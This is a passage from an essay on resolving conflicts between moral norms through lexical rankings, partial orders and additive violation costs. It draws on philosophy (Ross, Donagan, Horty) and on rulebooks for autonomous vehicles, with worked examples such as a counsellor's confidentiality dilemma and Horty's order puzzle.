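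In one of their examples, a car can stay behind an obstacle, squeeze past it within its lane, or cross the lane boundary by a shorter or a longer path. Getting past the obstacle has the highest priority. Staying in the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle come next, with neither ranked above the other, and taking a short path comes last. Every way past is then better than staying behind, and the shorter crossing is better than the longer one. But squeezing past is incomparable with either crossing, because it does worse on clearance and better on lane-keeping. The engineers' planner kept the car in its lane when they ranked lane-keeping above clearance, and crossed the boundary when they reversed that ranking. They welcome incomparability because it leaves manufacturers free to settle details that a regulator does not care about, but it leaves a person who has to act now without a complete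 answer.

Censi and colleagues used a code of about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all driving in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups, down to rules such as not scaring farm animals. They put human safety at the top but considered the order of the other groups open to discussion, and thought public debate and regulation should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability.

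Later work has used rulebooks to specify driving tests and to control vehicles. *ScenicRules* (2026) is a driving benchmark whose objectives, such as avoiding pedestrians and keeping a distance from the vehicle in front, form a rulebook. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) describes a controller and 25 rules for evaluating it, each of which is again a yes-or-no test at every time step. The rule against coming within about 63 centimetres of a pedestrian or cyclist has the same priority as the rule against coming within about 38 centimetres of a bike lane, even an empty one. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) extend the method to uncertain outcomes, which the original definition does not cover.

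### A trivial breach of an important norm

A ranking compares kinds of norm, but how much a violation matters also depends on the particular case. Preventing harm may usually matter more than keeping a promise, yet the harm can be slight and the promise very important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this objection to Ross and says it applies to most pairs of norms. It makes a similar point about roles. A defence attorney who learns from her client where a body lies has a general obligation to tell the family and a professional obligation to keep the secret, and neither type always prevails.

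Ross argued partly against Kant, who held that duties such as keeping promises and paying debts never give way to duties such as relieving distress. Ross accepted that promises normally come first, but thought they give way when the good at stake is very great and the promise is comparatively trivial.

Neither order of promise-keeping and beneficence fits Ross's judgment about when to break a promise. He imagined that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while another act would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom he had promised nothing. He thought that he should keep the promise, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking it. He said the same of a case in which A would receive the 1,001 units. Ross was arguing against the view that one should always produce the most good, but his example counts equally against ranking beneficence first, since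 one extra unit would then justify breaking any promise. If promise-keeping ranks first, even a million extra units would not justify breaking one.

In one nuTonomy experiment, Censi and colleagues made a car's planner believe that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. At 9.5 metres per second and with limited braking, the car could not avoid a collision. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake and so lowered the impact speed. When collisions for which the car would be at fault ranked above those that others caused, it stayed in its lane, where the impact would be faster. That may be defensible when the difference in speed is small, but the same ranking would also favour a fatal crash for which the car was not at fault over a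 scratch for which it was, unless a rule about human injury ranked higher.

Defenders of rankings can reply by ranking narrower norms, which might run "prevent serious injury", "keep important promises", "prevent minor harm" and "keep trivial promises". This gives the right answer for Ross's accident and lets an important promise take priority over a slight harm. But an injury that only just counts as serious then outranks any number of important promises, while one slightly less severe does not outrank even a single important promise. Dividing the norms more finely makes this jump smaller, but the list then looks like a record of verdicts on particular cases, and it will not help with a case nobody has judged yet.

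Alan Donagan instead kept moral rules absolute and built their exceptions into them as tacit conditions. For example, a borrower must return what he owes unless the owner has gone mad, so the rule does not apply to Plato's borrower and cannot conflict with another rule. This preserves the rules but misdescribes what happens to the owner. If the rule does not apply, he has no claim that the borrower has failed to meet, whereas Ross thought that an overridden promise still counts. Whoever writes the exceptions must also do the hard work of deciding when each rule applies.

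The objection shows that fixed rankings of general norms are not always correct, but it does not show that every ranking is wrong. Rawls conceded that a lexical order, in general, "cannot be strictly correct", and he defended it only as an approximation under special conditions. He also pointed out that even Ross placed moral worth above all non-moral values. For the counsellor, putting n1 first is plausible because the client means to hurt his brother. If the brother risked only a stubbed toe and revealing the secret could get the client killed, the same ranking would still favour the warning, and she should ignore the ranking.

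### A norm that conflicts with itself

Sophie breaks the same norm whichever child she chooses, so ranking norms cannot help her choose between them. But a method that compares violations can still rule out refusing to choose. If it measures a violation by how many of her children die, refusing is worse than choosing either child, because two die instead of one.

Her two remaining options now tie on that rule, so lexical priority breaks the tie with the next rule on the list. Suppose she has promised the older child a story that evening. If keeping promises comes next, she should save the older child. A small extra reason is enough to decide between options that really are equal, such as two equal sums of money, but few people would accept that a promised bedtime story settles Sophie's choice.

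A partial order describes Sophie's choice better. Suppose "save the older child" and "save the younger child" are separate norms, with neither ranked above the other. Refusing to choose breaks both, so it is worse than saving either child. Saving one child breaks the norm to save the other, and no higher norm justifies this. The two choices are therefore incomparable, and a lower-ranked norm about promises cannot make either one better. This explains how Sophie can have a clear reason to save one of her children but no reason to save either one over the other. It does not give her a way to choose, and ranking her other norms further would not either.

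### The skier

So far each action's violations have been certain, but an agent often doesn't know whether an action will break a norm. In that case, a ranking of outcomes does not yield a ranking of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve the complaint but not cure it completely. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it and the other will kill the patient, and she can't tell which is which. She knows that A will not have the best outcome, yet it seems clear that she should prescribe it. A ranking with "do not kill patients" at the top gives the same answer if it compares the chances of breaking the norm and not only what would actually happen.

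*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) discusses comparing chances through the case of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. He is innocent if he has no idea of the danger, but not if he is doing it on purpose. Suppose the highest norm forbids intentionally killing an innocent person, and nobody can be sure which kind of skier he is.

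If any chance of breaking the norm is enough to rule out the shot, then a one-in-a-million chance that he is innocent outweighs the ten lives, and would outweigh ten thousand. Similarly, if n1 ranked highest, the counsellor would have to report almost every angry remark by a client, because almost any such remark carries some chance of violence. Options would rarely tie exactly on the highest norm, so the other norms would rarely affect the choice. If the norm instead applied only when a violation was certain, it would almost never apply, because people are almost never completely certain.

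The natural compromise is a threshold, such as a norm that rules out a shot only if the chance that the skier is innocent is at least 5 per cent. Suppose two skiers on different slopes each threaten ten people, and each has an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Each shot is acceptable on its own. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or nearly 8 per cent, so if the norm applies to the two shots together, the agent must not fire both. If saving the ten people makes each shot a duty, she ought to shoot each skier and ought not to shoot both, which violates agglomeration. Believers in dilemmas who already reject that principle may be less troubled, but they rejected it for acts that cannot be combined, and she can fire both shots.

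The best reply comes from Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, who argue in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that constraints on killing protect individuals rather than groups, so the threshold should be applied to each skier separately. Each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent and killed, whether or not somebody shoots the other, so the agent may fire both shots and agglomeration still holds. The reply is harder to accept as the numbers grow. With a hundred such skiers, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is about 98 per cent, yet the view still allows every shot. Criminal courts already accept something similar, since a court that convicts only when it is very confident will still convict some innocent people over the years.

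A threshold for ignoring small risks has other difficulties. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities makes it much harder to decide rationally. One problem is that the result can depend on how one divides the possibilities. A 6 per cent chance of disaster exceeds a threshold of 5 per cent, but the same chance is ignored if one lists it as two separate disasters at 3 per cent each. Letting the threshold rise with the number of lives at stake would allow enough good to make up for a risk of breaking the highest norm, which lexical priority was supposed to prevent.

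Protecting individuals also leaves open how to treat repeated risks to the same person. Suppose the client makes a vague threat against his brother every week for twenty weeks, with a 1 per cent chance each week that he will act on it. If the counsellor considers each week by itself, the risk is always below 5 per cent and she never warns the brother. If she considers twenty weeks of silence as a single choice, the risk is about 18 per cent and she must warn him at the start. Her ranking of norms is the same either way, so she also needs a rule about which choices to consider together.

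## Can violations be added up as costs?

A ranking puts norms in order but does not measure how much more one matters than another. Violation costs supply that measure. Each norm has a positive numerical weight, and the cost of an action is the sum of the weights of the norms it breaks. The agent should choose the action with the lowest cost.

The counsellor might give her four norms the weights 5, 3, 2 and 1, or she might give them 8, 4, 2 and 1.

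| Action | Norms broken | Cost with 5, 3, 2, 1 | Cost with 8, 4, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | n1 | 5 | 8 |
| Warn the brother | n2, n3, n4 | 6 | 7 |
| Tell only the colleague | n1, n2, n3 | 10 | 14 |

Silence has the lowest total cost with the lower weights, and the warning has the lowest with the higher ones. Both sets of weights put the norms in the same order, so two people could rank the norms the same way and still disagree about what she should do. Adding costs never contradicts set inclusion, because every extra violation raises the total. Telling only the colleague therefore costs more than silence under any positive weights. If all the weights are equal, adding costs amounts to counting violations.

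Adding up costs also fits Ross's judgement about promises, whereas ranking promise-keeping either above or below beneficence does not. Suppose breaking the promise to A has the same cost as losing 200 units of good. Then one extra unit for B would not justify breaking it, but 300 extra units would.

### When weights reproduce a ranking

The weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 give the counsellor the same verdict as lexical priority did. Each weight is greater than the sum of all the lower ones (8 > 4 + 2 + 1, 4 > 2 + 1 and 2 > 1). Any weights with this property reproduce the lexical ranking for a finite list of yes-or-no norms, as the following proof shows.

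1. Take two actions that break different sets of norms, and find the highest norm on which they differ. Action *x* keeps it and action *y* breaks it. Call its weight *w*.
2. Both actions do the same on every norm above it, so those norms add the same amount to both costs.
3. Breaking the norm adds *w* to the cost of *y*.
4. At worst, *x* breaks every lower norm and *y* breaks none of them. This adds *L*, the sum of all the lower weights, to the cost of *x*.
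5. So *y* costs more than *x* by at least *w* − *L*, which is positive. The cheaper action is the one that lexical priority prefers.

If every combination of violations can occur, the property is also necessary. When *w* is no greater than *L*, breaking only the higher norm costs no more than breaking all the lower ones, although lexical priority treats it as worse. This happens with n1 when its weight is 5 and the other weights add up to 6.

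Weights that double at each step always have the property. Using them amounts to reading the counsellor's rows of ones and zeros as binary numbers, so that 0111 is 7, 1000 is 8 and 1110 is 14. But the weights soon become enormous. If an engineer ranked 200 driving rules in a single line, the top rule would weigh 2¹⁹⁹, or roughly 8 × 10⁵⁹. A computer can store that number easily, but nobody could arrive at it by thinking about how bad it is to break the rule, so the weights would only restate the ranking.

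### When no number will do

Violations often come in degrees, and then the equivalence can fail. Suppose the higher norm forbids injuring people and the lower one forbids breaking promises. With fixed weights and no limit on the number of promises, enough broken promises will outweigh an injury. A different formula still reproduces the ranking, by giving an action that injures *i* people and breaks *p* promises a cost of *i* + *p*/(*p* + 1). The fraction grows with every broken promise but never reaches 1, so no number of broken promises can outweigh one injury.

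No cost formula can represent a strict ranking of norms if violations of the higher norm vary continuously. For example, suppose a norm against causing pain ranks above a norm against lying, where the amount of pain can take any value from 0 to 1 and lying is yes-or-no. No function can give each combination of pain and lying a cost that preserves this ranking. The economist Gérard Debreu used this kind of ranking, called a lexical order, in 1954 as an example of a preference that real numbers cannot represent.

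1. For every degree of pain, causing that much pain and lying costs more than causing it without lying. So each degree of pain has a gap between two costs.
2. More pain without a lie is worse than less pain with one, however small the difference in pain. So the gap for the greater pain lies entirely above the gap for the lesser pain, and no two gaps overlap.
3. Every gap contains a fraction, and since the gaps don't overlap, each contains a different one.
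4. There are therefore at least as many fractions as degrees of pain. But Cantor proved that there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the cost function cannot exist.

An engineer can still find weights that give pain lexical priority over lying if her instruments record pain to the nearest hundredth, because a scale from 0 to 1 then has only 101 degrees. But one hundredth of a unit of pain must then outweigh every lie, which shows how extreme lexical priority is when it applies to degrees. A cost function that takes both pain and lying seriously must in some cases let avoiding a lie make up for slightly more pain. Many people will think it should, given the trouble that rankings had with trivial breaches of important norms.

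### The emergency vehicle and the cyclist

Engesser and Ciabattoni's framework for autonomous systems combines violation costs with an explicit description of what the agent believes. Its norms are conditional, such as "if an emergency vehicle is approaching, move right", and create an actual obligation or prohibition when the condition holds. Each norm concerns one simple act or fact, never an "either … or", so Ross' paradox about posting or burning the letter cannot be stated. A norm may govern another norm, as when a rule requires a ban on smoking wherever there is a ban on drinking. The same act can be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction.

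A decision problem in this framework consists of the facts, the agent's beliefs, the decisions open to her, and a list of norms with positive whole numbers as weights. An obligation counts as violated if it exists, its condition holds and the agent does not do what it requires. Prohibitions work in the same way. Each decision then has two costs:

- The **objective violation count** is the total weight of the norms that the decision breaks given the actual facts.
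- The **subjective violation count** is the highest total that the decision could incur in any situation compatible with the agent's beliefs.

An agent who can rely only on her beliefs chooses the decision with the lowest subjective count. In effect, she compares the worst case of each decision and picks the least bad. Engesser and Ciabattoni think assuming the best case would be unrealistic, and they see no justification for averaging over the possible situations, since these need not be equally likely.

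In the main example, an emergency vehicle is coming up behind a self-driving car. One norm, with weight 1, requires the car to move right. Another, with weight 2, forbids moving right if a cyclist is there. The car has no belief about whether a cyclist is there.

| Decision | Cost if there is no cyclist | Cost if there is a cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not move right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

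Objectively, the car should move right if the road beside it is clear and otherwise stay where it is. Subjectively, it should stay where it is in both cases.

That seems sensible for a car that has no information about cyclists, but the rule gives the same answer if the chance of a cyclist is one in a million. The rule also makes almost no use of the numbers. The car would stay put whether the second norm weighed 2 or 2 million, because only which weight is larger matters in this example.

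The obvious alternative is to multiply each cost by its probability. If the chance of a cyclist is *p*, moving right has an expected cost of 2*p* and staying has a cost of 1, so the car should move right whenever *p* is below one half. It would then swerve right even with a 40 per cent chance of hitting someone, which is unacceptable. The weights 1 and 2 were adequate for deciding which norm wins when both apply, but they don't measure how bad the violations are. For the car to stay put when the chance of a cyclist is 1 per cent, the cyclist norm would need a weight of at least 100.

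The counsellor has the same problem. Her weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 reproduced the strict ranking when the danger to the brother was certain. If she is unsure whether the client is serious and the danger has probability *p*, silence has an expected cost of 8*p* and the warning has a certain cost of 7, so she should warn the brother only if the danger is more than 87.5 per cent likely. Under the worst-case rule she should warn him whenever she cannot rule the danger out, which means reporting nearly every angry remark. If she thinks a 10 per cent chance is enough to justify a warning, n1 has to weigh more than 70.

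Engesser and Ciabattoni also make the objective and subjective counts agree by writing the norms in terms of the agent's beliefs. The car must now move right if it believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and does not consider a cyclist possible. It must not move right if it considers a cyclist possible. Each norm has weight 1. Suppose there is no cyclist but the car doesn't know this. Moving right costs 1 on both counts, and staying costs nothing. They prove that the two counts coincide if the agent's beliefs are true and the problem is "local", meaning that the agent's beliefs and decisions settle whether each norm exists, whether its condition holds and whether the agent complies.

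But the car still does what it did before, and the ambulance is still stuck behind it. The ambulance's delay just no longer counts as a violation, because the norm about making way has stopped applying. Alan Donagan did the same thing when he wrote exceptions into moral rules, and the objection to him applies here too. Whoever drafted the new condition had to decide that a possible cyclist matters more than a waiting ambulance, which is the judgement the weights were supposed to express.

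### Finding the cheapest decision

With three options, the counsellor can work out the costs by hand, but thirty independent yes-or-no choices would give her more than a billion combinations. For local problems, Engesser and Ciabattoni translate the search into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard computer science problem for which efficient programs exist.

Weighted partial MaxSAT is a variant of the satisfiability problem, or SAT. In SAT, one has to choose which variables are true and which are false so that every clause on a list is true. A clause is a statement such as "*p* or not *q*". In the variant, some clauses are hard and must be true, while the others are soft and each have a weight. The task is to satisfy all the hard clauses while keeping the total weight of the false soft clauses as low as possible.

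For the counsellor, let *b* mean that she warns the brother and *c* that she tells only the colleague. If both are false, she stays silent. A hard clause says that *b* and *c* are not both true. Further hard clauses introduce a variable for each norm that is true exactly when she breaks it:

- *z*₁ is true if and only if *b* is false.
- *z*₂ is true if and only if *b* or *c* is true.
- *z*₃ is true if and only if *b* or *c* is true.
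- *z*₄ is true if and only if *b* is true.

The soft clauses are "not *z*₁", "not *z*₂", "not *z*₃" and "not *z*₄", with weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. The program selects the warning, making *b* true and *c* false. This leaves the last three soft clauses false, with a total weight of 7, and no other choice gives a lower total.

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the translation takes polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Solving the translated problem can still be very slow in the worst case. They have not yet implemented the method or tested it on realistic examples. The translation covers only the rewritten version of the cyclist case, because the original is not local: the car's beliefs leave open whether a norm applies.

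### Do people trade norms off consistently?

Someone who weighs norms against each other should do so consistently. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people do. Most earlier experiments had used dilemmas with only two options, such as pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley or letting five others die, so participants had to satisfy one norm completely and ignore the other.

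Their dilemma allowed compromises. A country is certain to win a war but can choose how. If it fights only with conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers and almost no civilians will die. If it kills 4 million civilians by bombing, the enemy will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. It can also bomb less, sparing about six soldiers for every four civilians killed. Participants said which option they felt was morally right.

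The sample was 1,745 American adults recruited online in 2016. Each judged 21 versions of the dilemma twice, with every civilian death saving between 1.17 and 7 soldiers, depending on the version. In one round, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

Guzmán and colleagues measured consistency with a test from economics, the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Roughly, if someone's choices show, directly or through a chain of other choices, that she considers one outcome at least as right as another, then none of her other choices may show that she considers the second better. A participant could violate the axiom up to 152 times in a round. Simulated participants who answered at random had a median of 61 violations. The median was 45 for simulated participants who responded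 to the numbers as the real participants did on average but answered each question independently.

The real participants did far better. Between 71 and 78 per cent of them, depending on the round, had no violations. Some of these gave the same extreme answer every time, which makes inconsistency impossible. But 71 per cent of participants compromised in at least one round, and about 60 per cent of those who compromised in a given round also had no violations.

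These results support the idea that people weigh norms, but not that they add up fixed costs. With a fixed cost for each death, the country should kill no civilians if one civilian counts for more than one and a half soldiers, and all 4 million if one counts for less. A compromise is never better than both extremes. Lexical priority also recommends an extreme. The formula that fitted the average answers was still a sum of two parts, one for civilians and one for soldiers, but each part was close to a square root:

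value = √(*α* × civilians spared) + √((1 − *α*) × soldiers saved)

Here *α* is the weight on civilians. It was 0.61 when nobody was willing, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. With *α* at 0.61, the best choice in the case above is to spare about 2 million civilians and save about 3 million soldiers. Because of the square roots, each further death in a group matters more than the last, and a compromise avoids the worst losses on both sides. A method that adds violation costs can do the same if the cost of violating a norm rises more and more steeply with the degree of violation.

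Guzmán and colleagues go further and conclude that the mind has a specialised, unconscious system for moral trade-offs. They argue that nobody could stay consistent by deliberate reasoning, since that would require keeping track of as many as 435 comparisons. This argument doesn't seem to justify their conclusion. A person who always spared half the civilians and half the soldiers would also pass the test, apart from some rounding, because that choice maximises the product of the two numbers, and she could do so without remembering anything. The average participant didn't follow this rule, since the share of soldiers saved went up when bombing saved more of them per civilian, but some individuals may have used rules nearly as simple.

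The psychologist Joshua Greene objected to a different part of the argument. According to his dual-process theory, the refusal to harm bystanders comes from emotion and the wish to save the most lives comes from reasoning. He and Fiery Cushman had suggested that the emotional command cannot be weighed against anything else, which Guzmán and colleagues took to imply that people would never compromise. Greene replied in 2023 that his theory does not deny that people can make compromise judgements. Neither side disputes that people do compromise, but in *Reply to Greene* (2023), Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues argued that the theory still has no mechanism that would make compromises consistent with one another. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene accepted that the theory needs revision, but in response to a separate criticism, which questioned whether the two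 processes differ in speed.

The way the experiment put its questions gives more reason for worry. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) asked 500 people in three studies to compare cancer treatment programmes, one that saved more patients and one that caused less suffering. Some questions had people choose a programme or rate each one. Others had them fill in how many patients a programme would have to save to be ethically equal to its rival. People gave survival more priority when they filled in the number than when they chose or rated, and more when they saw the programmes side by side than when they saw them one after another. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) had found similar reversals in judgements about killing one person to save others.

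The two sets of findings are compatible. Participants in the war study always answered the same kind of question, so they could have been perfectly consistent and still have traded lives at a different rate if the question had taken another form. It makes sense for the weight on civilians to change when the soldiers have volunteered, because consent is morally relevant, but not when only the layout of the questionnaire changes. This sensitivity to layout should worry anyone who hopes to discover the right weights by asking people, since filling in the blank is the most direct way to ask. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* also points out that people outside the laboratory rarely have an explicit exchange rate in front of them.

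### Where the weights come from

In practice, designers often choose the weights themselves. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) describes a simulated rescue vehicle that scores 100 points for each victim rescued and 50 for each one on board. It loses 100 for each death, and smaller amounts for time and for exposure to hazard zones, which a norm requires it to avoid. In one example, the user sends the vehicle to rescue John, but it makes a detour to pick up Sheila and John's deadline passes. Leaving a norm out of the formula gives it a weight of zero. This formula has no term for the duty to the person the vehicle was sent to save, so abandoning John lowers the score no more than abandoning anyone else.

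*The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty 2014) lists specificity, reliability and authority as sources of the relative strength of reasons, and adds that people also reason about which of their reasons should count for more. A colonel's order takes priority over a major's, and a national law usually takes priority over a provincial one. But these sources mostly determine which reason is stronger, not by how much. A soldier may know that a colonel outranks a major without knowing whether one order from the colonel outweighs orders from three majors.

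The counsellor could instead start from cases she is sure about. If she is certain that she should warn the brother here, n1 must weigh more than n2, n3 and n4 together. If she is also certain that she should not break a confidence merely to follow office procedure, n2 must weigh more than n4. Each firm judgement gives her an inequality, and she can use any weights that satisfy all of them. This is a reasonable way to extend her judgements to new cases, provided she checks whether other weights that satisfy the inequalities would give a different answer. It cannot help her with the brother's case if she is unsure about that one.

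### Do reasons add up?

Even if each norm has the right weight, adding the weights may be wrong. The best argument for adding them is an example from Nair and Horty. Max is invited to a distant relative's wedding at an inconvenient time. He would not go just to see his aunt Olive, or just to see his aunt Petunia, but he would go to see both. A ranking of the three reasons cannot explain this, since the inconvenience ranks above each aunt. Adding weights explains it easily. If the inconvenience weighs 5 and seeing each aunt weighs 3, seeing both weighs 6, which is more than the inconvenience.

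But reasons that each support an act can together oppose it. In another of their examples, two symptoms each suggest a different disease that drug A treats, but together they suggest a third disease, for which drug A is the wrong treatment. A defender of adding could reply that the symptoms are only evidence, and that the doctor's real reason for prescribing anything is that it will cure the patient. This reply addresses the drug example but leaves open whether more basic reasons always add up. Nair and Horty knew of no successful account of which reasons combine and how strong the combination is.

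Overlapping norms cause the most trouble for the counsellor. Both n2 and n3 forbid her to tell the client's secret. With the weights 5, 3, 2 and 1, silence has the lower total, 5 against 6 for warning the brother, but only because n2 and n3 are counted separately. If her promise only restated the confidentiality she already owed the client, one could argue that breaking both norms should add 3 to the total, not 5. The total for warning would then be 4, and she should warn the brother.

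Some reasons clearly should not be counted separately. Anyone who has a reason to drive slower than fifty miles per hour also has a reason to drive slower than a hundred. If both had a weight, so should the reasons to drive slower than 99 and 98, and the total weight against a single act of speeding could grow without limit. Nair, in *Conflicting Reasons, Unconflicting ‘Ought’s*, distinguishes derivative reasons, which exist only because of other reasons, from non-derivative ones. A sensible rule would be to add up only the non-derivative ones. This rule excludes the extra speed limits but does not solve the counsellor's problem. Her duty of confidence comes from her job, and her promise comes from what she said to the client. Neither derives from the other, so the rule would count both, even though they protect much the same trust.

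One could give a cost to every combination of violations instead of to every norm. The counsellor could then decide directly how bad it is to break n2 and n3 together. But four norms have 15 possible combinations, and twenty norms have more than a million. Someone who can judge all of these no longer needs a method for combining the costs of individual violations.

### Many small breaches and one grave one

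Suppose that missing an appointment costs 1 and leaving someone in serious danger costs 1,000. If the counsellor could warn the brother only by missing 1,001 appointments with other clients, adding up the costs would imply that she should leave him in danger. Assigning a higher cost to violating n1 only raises the number of missed appointments needed to reach that conclusion. Most people would find the conclusion hard to accept, however large the number.

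She could let the cost of missed appointments level off, as in the formula *p*/(*p* + 1). The total would stay below 1 however many she missed. But the first missed appointment would add one half to the total and the thousandth less than a millionth, although the thousandth client has waited just as long as the first. This is also the opposite of what the war study found, where each further death counted for more.

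Defenders of adding can argue for the unwelcome conclusion in small steps. One grave injury seems less bad than ten injuries that are very slightly milder. Each of those seems less bad than ten that are slightly milder still. After enough steps, each injury is no worse than a wasted afternoon, but a vast number of them is worse than the one grave injury. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must either deny that "worse than" carries over from step to step or find a level of severity at which one injury is at least as bad as any number of slightly milder ones. Such a level would make a tiny difference in severity decisive, as happened when a ranking separated injuries that just counted as serious from those that just didn't. Adding and ranking therefore both have uncomfortable results, and the choice between them depends partly on which result one finds easier to accept.

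### Losses that nothing makes up for

Adding costs assumes that a single scale measures every violation, so that for any two actions, either one has a lower total cost or the totals are equal. Nair and Horty give two examples of conflicts about what to do in which neither reason is stronger, and only one fits this assumption. In that example, someone has accidentally promised a private dinner tonight to each of two identical twins, who would be equally disappointed. The two promises weigh the same, and any small advantage, such as a shorter drive, can decide between them.

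Sartre's student is the one that does not fit. If his reasons to stay and to leave were exactly equal, a slightly more comfortable boat to England would be enough reason to leave, and it plainly isn't. So his two options are not equal, yet neither seems better. Adding up costs also handles Sophie's choice no better than lexical priority does, since a promised bedtime story would again determine which child she should save.

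People's reluctance to make such comparisons does not prove them impossible. According to *Robots in the moral loop*, some trade-offs feel taboo and people resist making them explicitly, but a person may refuse to put a price on a life while regularly making decisions that imply one. The boat example is better evidence of impossibility, because the student could be willing to compare his duties and still find that the extra comfort makes no difference.

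The method can allow for this by using a range of weights and calling one action better than another only if its total cost is lower under every set of weights in the range. If some sets favour the student's mother and others favour his country, neither option is better, and a comfortable boat does not change that. But if the counsellor regards both 5, 3, 2, 1 and 8, 4, 2, 1 as reasonable weights, she can conclude only that telling the colleague is the worst option, and she still has to choose between silence and the warning.

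## What does a ranking require when one norm triggers another?

All four of the counsellor's norms apply to her before she chooses anything. In other cases, an agent's choice determines whether a further norm applies. Someone who borrows money acquires a duty to repay it, and a patient who goes out in the cold may then have to follow her doctor's order to wear a scarf. Following a minor norm can therefore trigger an important one, and people who agree on the ranking may still disagree about what the agent should do.

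### Norms with conditions

A conditional norm differs from a command to make an "if … then" sentence true. Hansen (2007), in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, shows this with the norm "if the police stop you, show your driving licence". In classical logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is equivalent to its contrapositive, "if not B, then not A". If the norm were a command to make such a sentence true, a driver without a licence would have an obligation to make sure that the police do not stop her, which may be prudent but is hardly what the norm requires.

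Drivers don't usually control whether the police stop them, but the same problem arises in Hansen's second example, where the unwanted obligation concerns something the agent does control. A man has orders to wear his best suit if it does not rain and a raincoat if it does. His suit is in the laundry. Without it, the only way to make both sentences true is for it to rain and for him to wear a raincoat. So he ought to wear a raincoat, and he can conclude this from the fact that his suit is in the laundry, without checking whether it is raining.

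Hansen therefore treats a conditional norm as a pair, made up of a condition and a demand. The pair is neither true nor false, so it has no contrapositive. He defines the relations between norms and facts as follows:

- The facts *trigger* a norm if they imply its condition.
- They *satisfy* it if they imply both its condition and its demand.
- They *violate* it if they imply its condition and the opposite of its demand.
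- A set of norms is *obeyable* if the facts leave open at least one course of events that violates none of them.

A person can obey a norm without satisfying it. When a friend tells Hansen to visit if he goes to Luxembourg next month, Hansen can stay at home all month and do nothing wrong. Hansen's test of obeyability resembles Marcus's test for whether a set of rules is consistent, but hers allows any possible world, while his holds the facts of the case fixed.

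### Input/output logic

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre had already built a family of logics on such pairs, called input/output logic, in which the facts are the input and the obligations are the output. In the simplest of these logics, the output is everything required by the norms that the facts trigger, plus whatever follows from those requirements. If the only norm is "if you have a cold, stay in bed", then the input "you have a cold" produces the obligation to stay in bed.

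Other members of the family add patterns of reasoning. One lets the reasoner use the facts again when working out what a demand requires. If people with a cold ought to stay in bed or wear a scarf, someone with a cold who is out of bed ought to wear a scarf. Another allows reasoning by cases, so someone who knows only that one of two norms applies can conclude that she ought to do what one or the other demands. Hansen proves that a natural way of combining the two patterns gives the same results as reading every norm as an "if … then" sentence, which brings back the conclusion that the driver without a licence must avoid the police.

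In a further pattern of inference, called deontic detachment, one norm's demand triggers another norm. If an agent ought to do A, and a norm requires her to do B if she does A, then she ought to do B. Logicians disagree about whether to accept this inference. In Hansen's example, an employee's job requires her to develop new methods. If she develops them, she owes it to herself to apply for a bonus, and if she doesn't, she must not apply. Deontic detachment implies that she ought to apply for the bonus, even if she never develops any new methods. Its defenders can reply that she ought to develop new methods and apply. They find "she ought to apply" no more uncomfortable than inferring "you ought to jump" from "you ought to put on your parachute and jump".

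None of this yet says what to do when the demands conflict.

### The order puzzle

John Horty's order puzzle combines triggering with a ranking. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, use it to compare three procedures for deriving obligations from ranked norms. Corporal O'Reilly has standing orders from three officers, and a higher number means a higher rank:

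- The Captain (1) dislikes the cold and orders him to turn the heat on in winter.
- The Major (2) wants to save energy and orders him to keep the window shut in winter.
- The Colonel (3) dislikes stuffy rooms and orders him to open the window whenever the heat is on.

It is winter, and O'Reilly controls both the heat and the window.

| Heat | Window | Colonel (3) | Major (2) | Captain (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
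| On | Open | keeps | breaks | keeps |
| On | Shut | breaks | keeps | keeps |
| Off | Open | not triggered | breaks | breaks |
| Off | Shut | not triggered | keeps | breaks |

Each outcome breaks at least one order, so the orders conflict. They are still consistent in Marcus's sense, because O'Reilly could obey all three in summer by leaving the heat off.

Lexical priority ranks leaving the heat off and the window shut first, because this breaks only the Captain's order, the least important of the three. Violation costs give the same result with any weights that follow the officers' ranks. Both methods compare finished outcomes. The puzzle arises only because many logics of norms start instead from the orders and determine which of them apply and what they require, which leaves room for disagreement about when the Colonel's order starts to count.

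### Greedy, Reduction and Optimization

Greedy repeatedly applies the highest-ranking norm that is already triggered and does not contradict the facts or an earlier result.

1. Winter triggers the orders of the Captain and the Major. The heat is not yet on, so the Colonel's order does not apply.
2. The Major outranks the Captain, so O'Reilly ought to keep the window shut.
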